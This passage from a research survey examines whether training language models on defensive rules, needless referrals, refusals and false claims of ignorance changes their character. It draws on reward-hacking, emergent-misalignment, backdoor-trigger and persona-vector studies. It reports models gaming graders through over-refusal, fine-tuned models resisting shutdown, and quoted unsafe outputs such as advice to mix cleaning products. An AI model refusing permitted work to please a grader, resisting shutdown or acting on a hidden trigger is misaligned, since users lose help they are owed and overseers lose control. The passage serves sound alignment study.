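which simplifies to $p > 1/3$. The model does best by refusing many questions that are probably harmless. A deduction of 0.01 points per word pushes it the same way, because refusals are short. For borderline questions the reward was openly lopsided, with 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering.

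A much larger model then judged the results against reference answers. It counted a reply as reward hacking if, among other things, the reply was an unnecessary refusal or was "overly safe but unhelpful". By this standard, 42.6% of the smallest model's replies were reward hacking, rising to 48.1% when the data included borderline questions. The rate fell to 18.3% in the largest model, but the judge still scored more than half of that model's replies below those from before reinforcement learning.

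A second reward, which also gave credit for words shared with the reference answer, cut the smallest model's rate from 42.6% to 25.5%. This reward also changed the points for refusing, but the break-even probability only moved from 33% to 36%, so the credit for content probably caused most of the drop. This suggests that a practical remedy is to use a grader that checks whether the reply contains an answer, so that the model gains less from caution alone.

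Rewards for accuracy can also push a model to say less. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a reward that a model could earn only if every sentence in its answer had support. In early runs the answers became much shorter within a few training steps, since a short answer has fewer sentences that can be wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discourages them from hedging to avoid errors. It allows a typical caption one to three hedges such as "roughly" or "some kind of", then multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each further hedge, so five extra hedges reduce it by almost 40%. Developers of safety training likewise mix in harmless requests to keep a model from refusing everything, as Kim and Kumar (2026) do in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*.

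So hedging and refusing can be forms of reward hacking. But these studies looked for the behavior in tasks like those used in training. None tested whether a model that had learned to refuse questions about pictures also became less honest about its mistakes.

Caution could also spread through the grader. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned reward models, which score answers for use in training, on 1,000 pairs of medical answers with the harmful one marked as better. One of these graders then scored the harmful answer higher in 87.6% of new pairs across eight subjects, up from zero. Its matched control was trained to favor the politer of two sound medical answers, which also tended to be the vaguer one, and it scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the pairs. By analogy, a grader trained to reward referrals in conversations about grief might start rewarding them in conversations about rent.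 A model trained with that grader would send the tenant to a lawyer because training had rewarded referrals, and no change of character would be needed to explain it. This is only a guess, because Puri and Prakash didn't train any model with their altered graders.

### Obedience or pleasing the grader

Whether the reward-hacking results apply to a defensive rule depends on how the model gets the rule. Suppose a company includes the therapist rule in the instructions that the model reads during training, and the grader checks that the model follows it. If the model then refers the man to a therapist when he wants some lines to read over his dog's grave, it serves him poorly, but it is doing what its developer openly asked. Now suppose the company only instructs the model to be helpful, while the grader gives extra credit for every disclaimer. The model can then score well by hedging to please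 the grader, at the expense of the task.

The experiments on cheating cover the second case. The best evidence on the first comes from Anthropic's production study, where explicitly asking the model to cheat during training (a form of inoculation prompting) largely stopped the misalignment from spreading. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that this happens because cheating on request doesn't mark the assistant as malicious. If the same holds for caution, an open instruction to refer people should be less likely to affect a model's character than a hidden preference for referrals in the grading.

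The rule in Claude's constitution falls between the two, because the developer sincerely wants referrals, but only for the user's benefit. The model could see this as an order or as a grader with a blind spot.

Even in the second case, the evidence that the effect would spread to misalignment is weak. In 2024, it took training on a series of increasingly blatant forms of cheating to produce tampering in 0.14% of trials, and the higher rates reported later come from models that learned to defeat tests or game a stated criterion. Adding an unneeded disclaimer is much milder than any of this cheating. Training would more plausibly produce a model that hedges whenever a grader seems likely to approve, which would be a modest change in its character.

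The method of Højmark and colleagues could test for this, with disclaimers as the feature $f$. Researchers would start with two copies of a model that had been rewarded for hedging. One copy would learn that the grader likes disclaimers and the developer dislikes them, and the other would learn the reverse. If the model hedges to please graders, the copy whose grader dislikes disclaimers should drop them. If the model is obedient, each copy should follow the developer's preference. If it hedges out of habit or to protect itself, both copies should use disclaimers about equally often.

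## Broad effects from training data with no harmful content

Researchers have fine-tuned models on data with no harmful content, and in several cases the models changed broadly. These experiments test whether models trained on reckless advice or insecure code become broadly misaligned because that data is harmful. If so, training on defensive rules is unlikely to have the same effect.

### Bird names, dishes and a dictator's tastes

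In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the insecure-code study, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges about birds. In each, the user asks for the name of a species and the assistant gives an outdated 19th-century name. After this training, the model behaved as if it were in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

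Researchers fine-tuned the model on another dataset to name only Israeli dishes when a user asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Fine-tuning had made its internal features related to Israel in general more active, but not its features for Israeli food, so the training had evidently changed something broader than the habit in the examples.

Neither of these models became malicious, but a third did after training on 90 personal details that match Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. Each detail is harmless and true of many people, but the model connected them, behaved like Hitler and became broadly misaligned. This shows that a filter that checks examples one at a time can miss a harmful combination. It is weaker evidence that a harmless habit can produce malice, because the details together describe Hitler.

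The researchers also gave the Hitler examples a distinctive format and mixed them into a training set in which 97% of the examples showed ordinary good behavior. The resulting model behaved like Hitler when a prompt used that format and normally otherwise. So adding ordinary training data may limit a change to prompts with certain cues without removing it. If the therapist rule had a bad effect on a model, the effect might appear only when users sound sad, which is when it would matter most.

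The bird model could have learned to be old-fashioned only about birds, and this would have fitted its training data equally well. Betley and colleagues explain why it didn't by comparing fine-tuning to weighing two hypotheses. Let $H_b$ be the broad hypothesis that the assistant speaks from the 19th century, and $H_n$ the narrow one that it does so only when someone asks about birds. Given the training data $D$, the odds between them are

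$$\frac{P(H_b \mid D)}{P(H_n \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_b)}{P(D \mid H_n)} \cdot \frac{P(H_b)}{P(H_n)} = \frac{P(H_b)}{P(H_n)}.$$

Both hypotheses predict the training data equally well, so the result depends on which was more plausible before the fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 had learned from many texts by 19th-century speakers, and presumably from none by a modern speaker who sounds Victorian only when discussing birds. The researchers present this explanation as speculation after the fact and say they have no general theory that predicts such effects.

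By the same reasoning, the therapist rule should be less likely than the bird names to generalize broadly. Many people in human writing are frank about most things and still tell an unhappy friend to see a counselor, so it's plausible that a model would learn the rule without becoming more cautious in general. This is only a guess about the model's prior, but it shows why a particular harmless dataset won't necessarily generalize broadly just because some can.

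### Unpopular tastes and crude answers

In two experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, models became misaligned after training on data that doesn't describe a villain. For *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on open questions about taste in subjects such as music and architecture. In each answer, the assistant names something most people dislike. The model then gave misaligned answers an average of 15.9% of the time on the insecure-code study's evaluations. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as strongly, had a notably smaller effect. The result also held for Qwen2.5-32B, and when the answers expressed the unpopular tastes mildly and explained them at length.

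However, these unpopular tastes were already associated with misalignment. Woodruff had noticed that models misaligned by training on lies, medical disinformation or reward hacking tended to prefer such things. He selected some of these preferences for the dataset and had Claude generate more. One reader of the post also asked whether the model had become evil or just contrary, and suggested testing it on opinions that are unpopular but decent, such as the view that people shouldn't follow their passion when choosing a career.

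For *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, an experiment that took an afternoon, Bostock (2025) had Claude write 200 answers that were correct but involved excrement wherever possible. For example, when asked for a test that a doctor might order, the assistant suggests a stool sample. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on these answers and asked it each of the eight questions from the insecure-code study 200 times. Harmful replies were rare but more common than in a control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. In one, the model encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

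Bostock plotted harmfulness scores instead of reporting a rate, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code study, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these questions. The matched control partly addresses this, but training on the crude answers also required a larger change to the model. The training loss fell from about 6 nats (natural-logarithm units) to near 1 for the crude answers, and from about 3 to near 1 for the ordinary ones. If these are averages per token, the original model gave a typical token of the crude answers a probability of about $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, compared with 5% for the ordinary answers.

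This suggests a different explanation, proposed by a commenter, that models may represent "normal" and "aligned" behavior in overlapping ways, so that training on anything abnormal weakens both. A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, used the crude answers rewritten in the language of non-dual spirituality, so that a litter box and the person who provides it become "undivided awareness". The loss started even higher, at about 7 nats, but the model became less misaligned than Bostock's, so strangeness alone is apparently not enough. It is less clear which kinds of strangeness matter, but *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* suggests that the result depends on the kind of norm an answer breaks.

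These are small, informal experiments, and only Woodruff's has a substantial measured effect. They are still useful for thinking about referrals, because suggesting a therapist is among the least strange things an AI assistant can do, and models already do it in most of their answers about mental health. If harmless data causes misalignment only when the answers are odd or break a social norm, most referral training wouldn't cause it. The exception would be a referral that replaces something the user plainly asked for, such as the lines for the dog's burial.

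### How often ordinary data does this

In a class project at Georgia Tech, students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on datasets that people use in practice, from areas such as finance, fiction and customer support. They then tested each model on 48 questions that the insecure-code team had chosen in advance, asking each question 15 times. When a language model graded the answers in the usual way, several of the fine-tuned models appeared to have emergent misalignment.

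When the students read the answers that the grader had marked as misaligned, they found other explanations for many of them. One user planned to try borrowed diving gear in the ocean without training, and the model trained on fiction replied with a long, rambling comic monologue. The grader marked this as misaligned, though the model was mainly writing in the style it had just learned. Models trained to write database queries answered personal questions with database queries. The customer-support model told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which looks more like a gap in its knowledge than malice.

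The students then told the grader what each model had been trained on and asked it to count only changes that went beyond a style or habit carried over from that training. Measured misalignment fell sharply, though the finance and fiction models still showed traces of it on some kinds of questions. The new grader may have been too lenient, since its instructions described what to excuse. Style and harm can also occur together, as when a model trained to answer in capitals told a user to raise their dose of Xanax to 30 mg. But the correction is large enough to cast doubt on low misalignment rates from any study whose results nobody has checked by hand. The correction also matters for cautious training, because a model that answers "I've had enough of my husband" with only a referral is repeating its training, and a grader shouldn't count that as a new trait.

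However, ordinary-looking data can have side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets that read much like normal training data but make a model more likely to show one of eight unrelated behaviors. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers, and the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and tried to name a behavior that each one causes. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

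The number of datasets is weak evidence of how common such effects are, because the search was designed to find them. Ye and colleagues add that the effects are often modest and that some disappeared when they repeated the training. Of the 64 datasets they showed to researchers, 67% made the model more likely to resist being shut down. They think this happened because the original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, whereas the fine-tuned models engaged with the questions. A model can therefore seem to acquire a bad trait by becoming less cautious, and refusal training could hide a bad trait.

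Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, made it less honest, and that Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without the component responsible, which also covered robustness against adversarial agents. So a developer that cares a lot about its model's character can still miss, at least for a time, a side effect of training that looks routine.

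### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

Some cautious answers are false, such as when a model claims not to know something it knows. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether false training data has broad effects even when its content is harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

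The researchers had the model write wrong answers and then rewrite each one three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated all the versions for wrongness, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. The training data contained only the questions and answers, without the instruction to be wrong, and a control set contained correct answers. In a version of the experiment with a smaller model, one arithmetic problem has the correct answer 108, while a level-one solution gives 110 and a level-three solution gives 324. The scale is rough. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, Madrid counts as level one, London as level three and the Gulf of Mexico as level five.

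The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of the unrelated questions from the insecure-code study after training on the mildest arithmetic errors, and to more than 60% after training on the worst, which caused little loss of general ability. Worse errors also led to more misalignment in the other three subjects and on a second set of tests. The team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

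The researchers suspected that what matters is how strongly the model disbelieves what it is learning to say, and they measured belief in two ways:

- A multiple-choice question offers the true answer and one answer from each level of wrongness. The measure is the probability that the model gives to each option, averaged over different orderings.
- A truthfulness probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and scores how far the model represents a statement as true.

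The less probability the original model assigned to a training set's answers, the more misaligned training on them made it. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject, but each subject had only five levels of wrongness.

After the fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers to open questions, and the probe became worse at distinguishing those answers from true ones as the training data became more wrong. In multiple choice, however, the model still preferred the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this mismatch internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. But the training questions were all open ones, so the model may simply not have learned to answer wrongly in another format. Very wrong answers are also very odd, so this experiment can't fully separate the effects of disbelief from those of the strangeness that Bostock's readers suspected.

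Wrong mathematics doesn't always have such a large effect, either. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on wrong mathematics answers. The average rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was zero to two decimal places, although deception rose by 0.31 on their scale. They used different models and data, and a learning rate one fifth as high, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

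### The same falsehood, asserted or believed

A second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* comes closer to isolating belief. The team chose 12 facts that the original model clearly held to be true, such as that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that didn't assume either outcome and produced three sets of answers, one true and two false.

Both false sets contain the same false claim, for example that Remain won the referendum. To produce the "instructed-false" set, the researchers told the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, using this claim, and never to acknowledge that it was false. For the "immersive-false" set, they described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They then deleted these instructions and trained on the questions and answers alone.

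All the models trained on false answers learned to assert the falsehood. To see whether they also came to believe it, the researchers calculated

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the probe's average scores for statements of the true and false versions, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated prompts. A high value means that the model still represents the truth as true while saying the opposite. At zero or below, the falsehood has taken the truth's place.

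In the instructed-false models, misalignment rose with surviving belief. The correlation was 0.96 on the insecure-code study's questions, excluding a fact about Pluto that caused more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. The immersive-false models mostly came to believe the falsehood, and they were less misaligned than the instructed-false models for all 12 facts on those questions. On the second set of tests, they were less misaligned for 11 facts and tied on the other. The gap was wide for some facts, such as which ocean is the largest, and almost zero for others.

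This is good evidence that the way a model learns a falsehood matters as well as the falsehood itself. It doesn't settle the role of belief, because immersive-false training caused less misalignment even at the same level of surviving belief. Something else in the answers must contribute. The model may have picked up traces of the instruction to deceive. The same model wrote the answers and then trained on them, and other experiments have shown that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Knowingly Wrong* doesn't rule out this explanation.

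Screening the training data didn't reveal which version would do more damage. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false set, and GPT-4o, which the team asked to look for harm, flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged more than 75% of the answers in sets of openly bad medical and financial advice. Their failure to flag the false answers is unsurprising, since those answers contain nothing harmful.

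Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, scored both false sets as more dishonest than the true ones. But on average they scored the two false sets about equally, so they did not reliably predict that one would cause more misalignment. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the two false sets apart 89% of the time, but it relied on wording specific to each fact, and its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it hadn't seen.

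### Refusals that state a falsehood

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on facts, not refusals, and they note that training a model to deflect or withhold information is different and has not been tested. Applying their results to caution is therefore an inference, but the results suggest a distinction between two kinds of refusal that are equally unhelpful.

Suppose a company trains its model to tell a tenant who asks about her deposit, "I have no information on that." The model does have the information, so it learns to say something it probably represents as false, much like the claim that Remain won. "I won't discuss that" would tell the tenant just as little, but it would be true. Suggesting that she consult a lawyer wouldn't be false either. If training a model to assert things it disbelieves causes the misalignment, the false claim of ignorance is the riskiest of the three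 answers, even though a content filter would pass them all.

Many cautious answers fall in between. "I can't give legal advice" is true if it means the developer forbids it, but doubtful if it means the model is unable to. When a model weakens an answer without saying so, the answer contains no false sentence but implies that the model can do no better. *Knowingly Wrong* tested only outright false statements, so it is unclear whether a misleading impression would have a similar effect.

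The analogy could also fail because a claim of ignorance is about the model rather than the world. The researchers kept only facts that the original model already believed. The model may not have equally firm beliefs about what it knows, in which case a false claim of ignorance would contradict its beliefs less. Claims of ignorance are also common in assistants' answers, unlike the claim that Remain won, so they may not be unusual for the model.

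An experiment could separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of refusing. Researchers would train four models to refuse questions, two on a subject they know well, such as tenancy law, and two on a subject they can't know, such as the bylaws of an invented town. In each pair, one model would say "I have no information on that" and the other "I won't discuss that". Only the model that claims ignorance of tenancy law would be saying something false. If falsehood causes the damage, that model should become less honest elsewhere and the other three should not. If all four become more evasive, refusing itself is the more likely cause.

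The tests should begin with tasks similar to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models fine-tuned on harmful data behaved worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to that data. The average correlation between a question's distance from the data and bad behavior was -0.73. If refusals work the same way, a model that falsely denies knowing about deposits would be much more likely to mislead users about other legal questions than to hide a mistake in a spreadsheet.

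## Persona vectors and what they show about cautious traits

The experiments so far measure a model's character by its answers, which makes it hard to tell a new trait from a habit carried over from training. Researchers can also look for the trait in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. If training on referrals made a model more self-protective, researchers might detect this in its activations even during a conversation about spreadsheets.

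### Building a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it. For each trait, the researchers write instructions to show the trait and instructions to show its opposite, with five phrasings of each. The model answers 20 prompts under each phrasing. A second model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both.

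They then average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. For a trait $t$ and a layer $\ell$ (one of the few dozen steps in a model's computation), the persona vector is

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x),$$

where $D_t^+$ contains the answers that show the trait, $D_t^-$ contains those that don't, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of answer $x$. Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction removes most of what comes from the subject matter.

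Researchers can add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. If the answers then show more of the trait, the direction affects behavior and doesn't merely accompany it. They can also use the vector to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model. They run the same test questions before and after, take the change in the average activation, and project it onto the vector:

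$$s = \frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of several thousand. If answers that refer people needlessly average $(5, 3)$ and answers that don't average $(2, -1)$, the persona vector is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. A company fine-tunes the model on the therapist rule, and its average activation on a set of test questions moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 2)$. The change is $(2, 1)$, so $s = (2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/5 = 2$, or 40% of the distance between the two kinds of answers. If $s$ were 0.5 for a matched control, the referrals would account for the other 1.5. A change of $(4, -3)$ would be more than twice as large, but $s$ would be 0 because the change is at right angles to the persona vector, which can only detect the trait it was built to detect.

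Chen and colleagues proposed such measurements for monitoring fine-tuning and filtering training data. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) summarize that work's main finding as that the later stages of training can push a model's character along these directions, often unexpectedly. Researchers can screen data on the same principle by computing a model's activations on the proposed training answers before training on them. But in *Knowingly Wrong*, persona vectors didn't reliably distinguish the more damaging of the two false-fact datasets.

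Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that some of these directions form early. Using saved copies of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, they could build working vectors for some traits after only 0.22% of its pretraining. These early vectors also steered the finished chat model. This supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens characters a model has already learned from human writing, rather than creating them. However, the study covered only evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, so it doesn't show when a model learns to represent a cautious character, or whether it represents one as a single direction.

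### The persona behind bad advice

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found such a character behind the misalignment that training on wrong advice had caused in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder rather than starting from a list of traits. The autoencoder, a second network, broke activations down into 2.1 million features, each active only occasionally. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

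The strongest feature was the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Changes in its activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the advice and code experiments.

This feature's activity rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score on the behavioral tests was still zero. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which had also scored 0% on the main questions. A weak effect of cautious training might therefore be visible in a model's activations before it affected many answers.

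It is hard to know which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues selected these ten because they controlled misalignment. Most relate to sarcasm, fiction or harsh criticism, and none relates to caution. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Referrals would probably activate other features again, and a model could become more evasive even if its toxic persona feature didn't change.

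*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether a model needs such a persona to become misaligned. In a variation on the usual method, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

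Nadaf did this for code and three other subjects and kept the four directions that best captured the difference in each. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. Evidently, the model already represented a reckless speaker in much the same way across subjects before any harmful fine-tuning.

The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while keeping its activations out of this shared subspace. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation replaces each activation $h$ with

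$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

The intervention reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona component to a model that hadn't received the harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that bad advice spreads through a shared persona. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject may already be part of the broader disposition. The intervention may also have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so the subspace matters more for acquiring the behavior than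 for expressing it. All of these results come from one model.

The choice of prompts makes the experiment unusually relevant to cautious training. If bad advice pushes a model toward the reckless end of this contrast, and caution is at the other end, then training on cautious answers might push the model away from misalignment. That would be evidence against cautious training causing misalignment, but not against it changing the model's character in other ways. The contrast was also not designed to separate care for the listener's interests, which "carefully cautious" presumably implies, from defensive rules that protect the speaker.

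Steering a model away from a bad persona doesn't always help, either. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a model with 7 billion weights, in which steering away from the persona direction during harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt think the training compensated for the steering. They ran each condition only once, and their model was learning bad behavior rather than caution, so the result mainly shows that one can't predict the outcome of training from whether the model is steered toward or away from a persona.

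### A direction for over-referral

The closest thing to a persona vector for defensive referral is in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), which builds vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits are ways a clinician might behave, including "risk-averse" or "over-referral". The paper describes this trait, along with a "protocol-rigid" style, as a failure in which the clinician escalates or follows a script instead of using any judgment. One test question for over-referral comes from someone who has been more stressed than usual at work and can't unwind at night.

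The two styles resemble Anthropic's two versions of the worry about Claude. Over-referral would fit a model motivated by self-protection, and protocol rigidity would fit one motivated by satisfying formal requirements. But the descriptions specify behavior, not motive, so a vector for over-referral isn't necessarily a vector for self-protection.

To sort the traits, a judge model scored how strongly each one appeared in a model's answers, from 0 to 100. Zeng and colleagues then steered with the vector at increasing strengths and recorded the gain at the highest. They used three labels:

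- A trait is natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- It is steerable if it scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10.
- It is intractable if it scores below 70 and steering adds little, or if the researchers can't build a usable vector.

Six clinician traits were natural in both models, including empathy, trustworthiness and willingness to own mistakes. Over-referral was not among them, so it scored below 70 in both. Of the other 11 traits, each model had ten that were steerable and one that was intractable, and the intractable trait differed between the models. It follows that steering increased over-referral by at least 10 points in one of the models and probably in both. (Zeng and colleagues also write that all ten traits rated undesirable were steerable, which doesn't quite fit their own counts.)

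Steering raised clinician traits by an average of 18 points in Qwen3-8B and 12 in gpt-oss-20b. Over-referral was not among the five most steerable traits in either model, so it gained less than about 37 points in Qwen3-8B and 30 in gpt-oss-20b. Protocol rigidity gained 39 points in Qwen3-8B, the third-largest gain of all 53 traits.

A board-certified psychologist who hadn't seen the results rated seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten, including over-referral, as undesirable. All six natural traits were among the seven rated desirable, so both models' default behavior largely matched this one expert's view of good practice.

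This finding is compatible with the high referral rates in *Curbside Chatbots*, which tested different models on different questions. A model can refer someone to a doctor without leaving all the judgment to the doctor, for example by giving useful advice about stress and adding that a doctor could help.

The survey shows that at least one ordinary chat model has a usable direction for over-referral, and that steering the model along that direction makes it over-refer more often. It doesn't show that refusal or referral training pushes a model the same way. Researchers steer a model while it runs, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights and might produce referrals differently. The vectors may also be less specific than their names suggest, because Zeng and colleagues didn't compare them with random vectors of the same length. The model gpt-oss-20b judged all the answers in the survey, including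 its own.

Prompting a model to be cautious can fail to make it more cautious. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), researchers prompted medical language models to act as a cautious or a bold emergency physician. In three of the models, both styles slightly increased the willingness to take risks, compared with an emergency physician of no particular style. The experiment did not use persona vectors, but building one also starts with prompts of this kind. Researchers who want a vector for caution should therefore check whether the prompted answers are actually cautious.

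To test whether referral training moves a model toward over-referral, researchers could calculate $s$ for a model trained on the therapist rule and for its matched control. The usual method averages activations over each model's own answers, so a model that keeps writing "please see a therapist" would score higher simply because its answers contain referrals. Following Nadaf's use of identical text, researchers could instead have both models read the same answer to a question about a spreadsheet, so that any difference between their scores couldn't come from the wording.

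Another vector in the survey, "repair/accountability", may be better for testing Anthropic's prediction. A clinician who scores high on it admits mistakes and apologizes without making excuses, while one who scores low plays down the problem or rationalizes. If referral training lowered a model's projection on this vector, that would be evidence that the training had affected the model's broader character. A rise in over-referral might only mean that the narrow habit had become more general.

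There is some reason to think accountability would hold up. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two traits at once. In 40 of 120 pairs of steerable traits, both traits fell well below the level each had reached alone. This happened in none of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait, and accountability is natural in both models. But the researchers only combined general traits such as anger and conscientiousness, and never tried over-referral with accountability.

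### Where a cautious professional would lie

Lu and colleagues asked a broader question, namely how an AI assistant's normal character compares with all the other characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They also recorded the models' activations when they answered as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the difference

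$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i,$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation of the normal assistant and $r_1, \dots, r_R$ are the averages for the roles that the model fully adopted.

This axis closely matches the main way the roles differ. Consultants, reviewers and lawyers are near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits are near the other. When the researchers repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, they found "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" on the assistant's side and "flippant" and "bitter" on the other.

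A cautious professional would therefore probably be close to the normal assistant. If training on sensible referrals moves a model toward such a character, it would change the model only slightly.

A *defensive* professional is harder to place on the axis. Such a person may be calm and methodical, which are traits on the assistant's side, but "transparent" and "flexible" are on that side too, and someone who hides errors and refers every client elsewhere is neither. Two lawyers could have the same position on the axis even if one uses her judgment and the other only avoids liability. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation among roles, so a model could become more defensive without moving much along this axis.

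The axis also suggests a possible benefit of cautious training. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users tended to move the models away from their normal character. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by keeping the model's activations within their normal range along the axis. Referral training might make a model safer in such conversations by keeping it more firmly in a professional role, even if some of the referrals were unnecessary. Nobody has shown that it does, and it might equally teach the model to repeat a phrase without stabilizing its character.

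Misalignment also isn't simply a departure from the assistant's character. Nadaf's subspace partly overlapped the assistant direction, but the intervention still reduced misalignment to zero after Nadaf removed the overlap. A model could therefore be close to the normal assistant along that direction and still have changed in an important way.

### Persona and refusal

Training a model to refuse would be more likely to change its character if refusal and persona shared directions. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared them in two small open models and found that the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to both the compliant-persona direction and the Assistant Axis. So refusing is not just the reverse of having a compliant character.

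Persona and refusal still interact. Steering toward the compliant persona made both models refuse harmful requests much less often, and one almost stopped refusing, though many of the answers it gave instead were incoherent. Removing the persona component from certain late layers brought the refusals back. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still works out that it should refuse, but that its persona affects whether it expresses the refusal.

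This is an effect of persona on refusal, while the worry about defensive rules is that training a model to refuse changes its persona. The nearly right angle between the two directions is slight evidence against that worry, because a shift along the refusal direction alone would barely change the projection on the compliant persona. But fine-tuning can change many directions at once, and these two interact despite the angle between them, which shows that angles predict behavior poorly.

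Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that steering meant to prevent a model from learning one trait during training can also change how often it refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy while adding the persona vector for that trait, then removed the vector. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the model should learn less of it from the data. With the hallucination vector, the models complied with far fewer harmful requests, and this change was larger than the reduction in hallucination. With the sycophancy vector, the changes in refusal were smaller, and their direction varied between safety tests.

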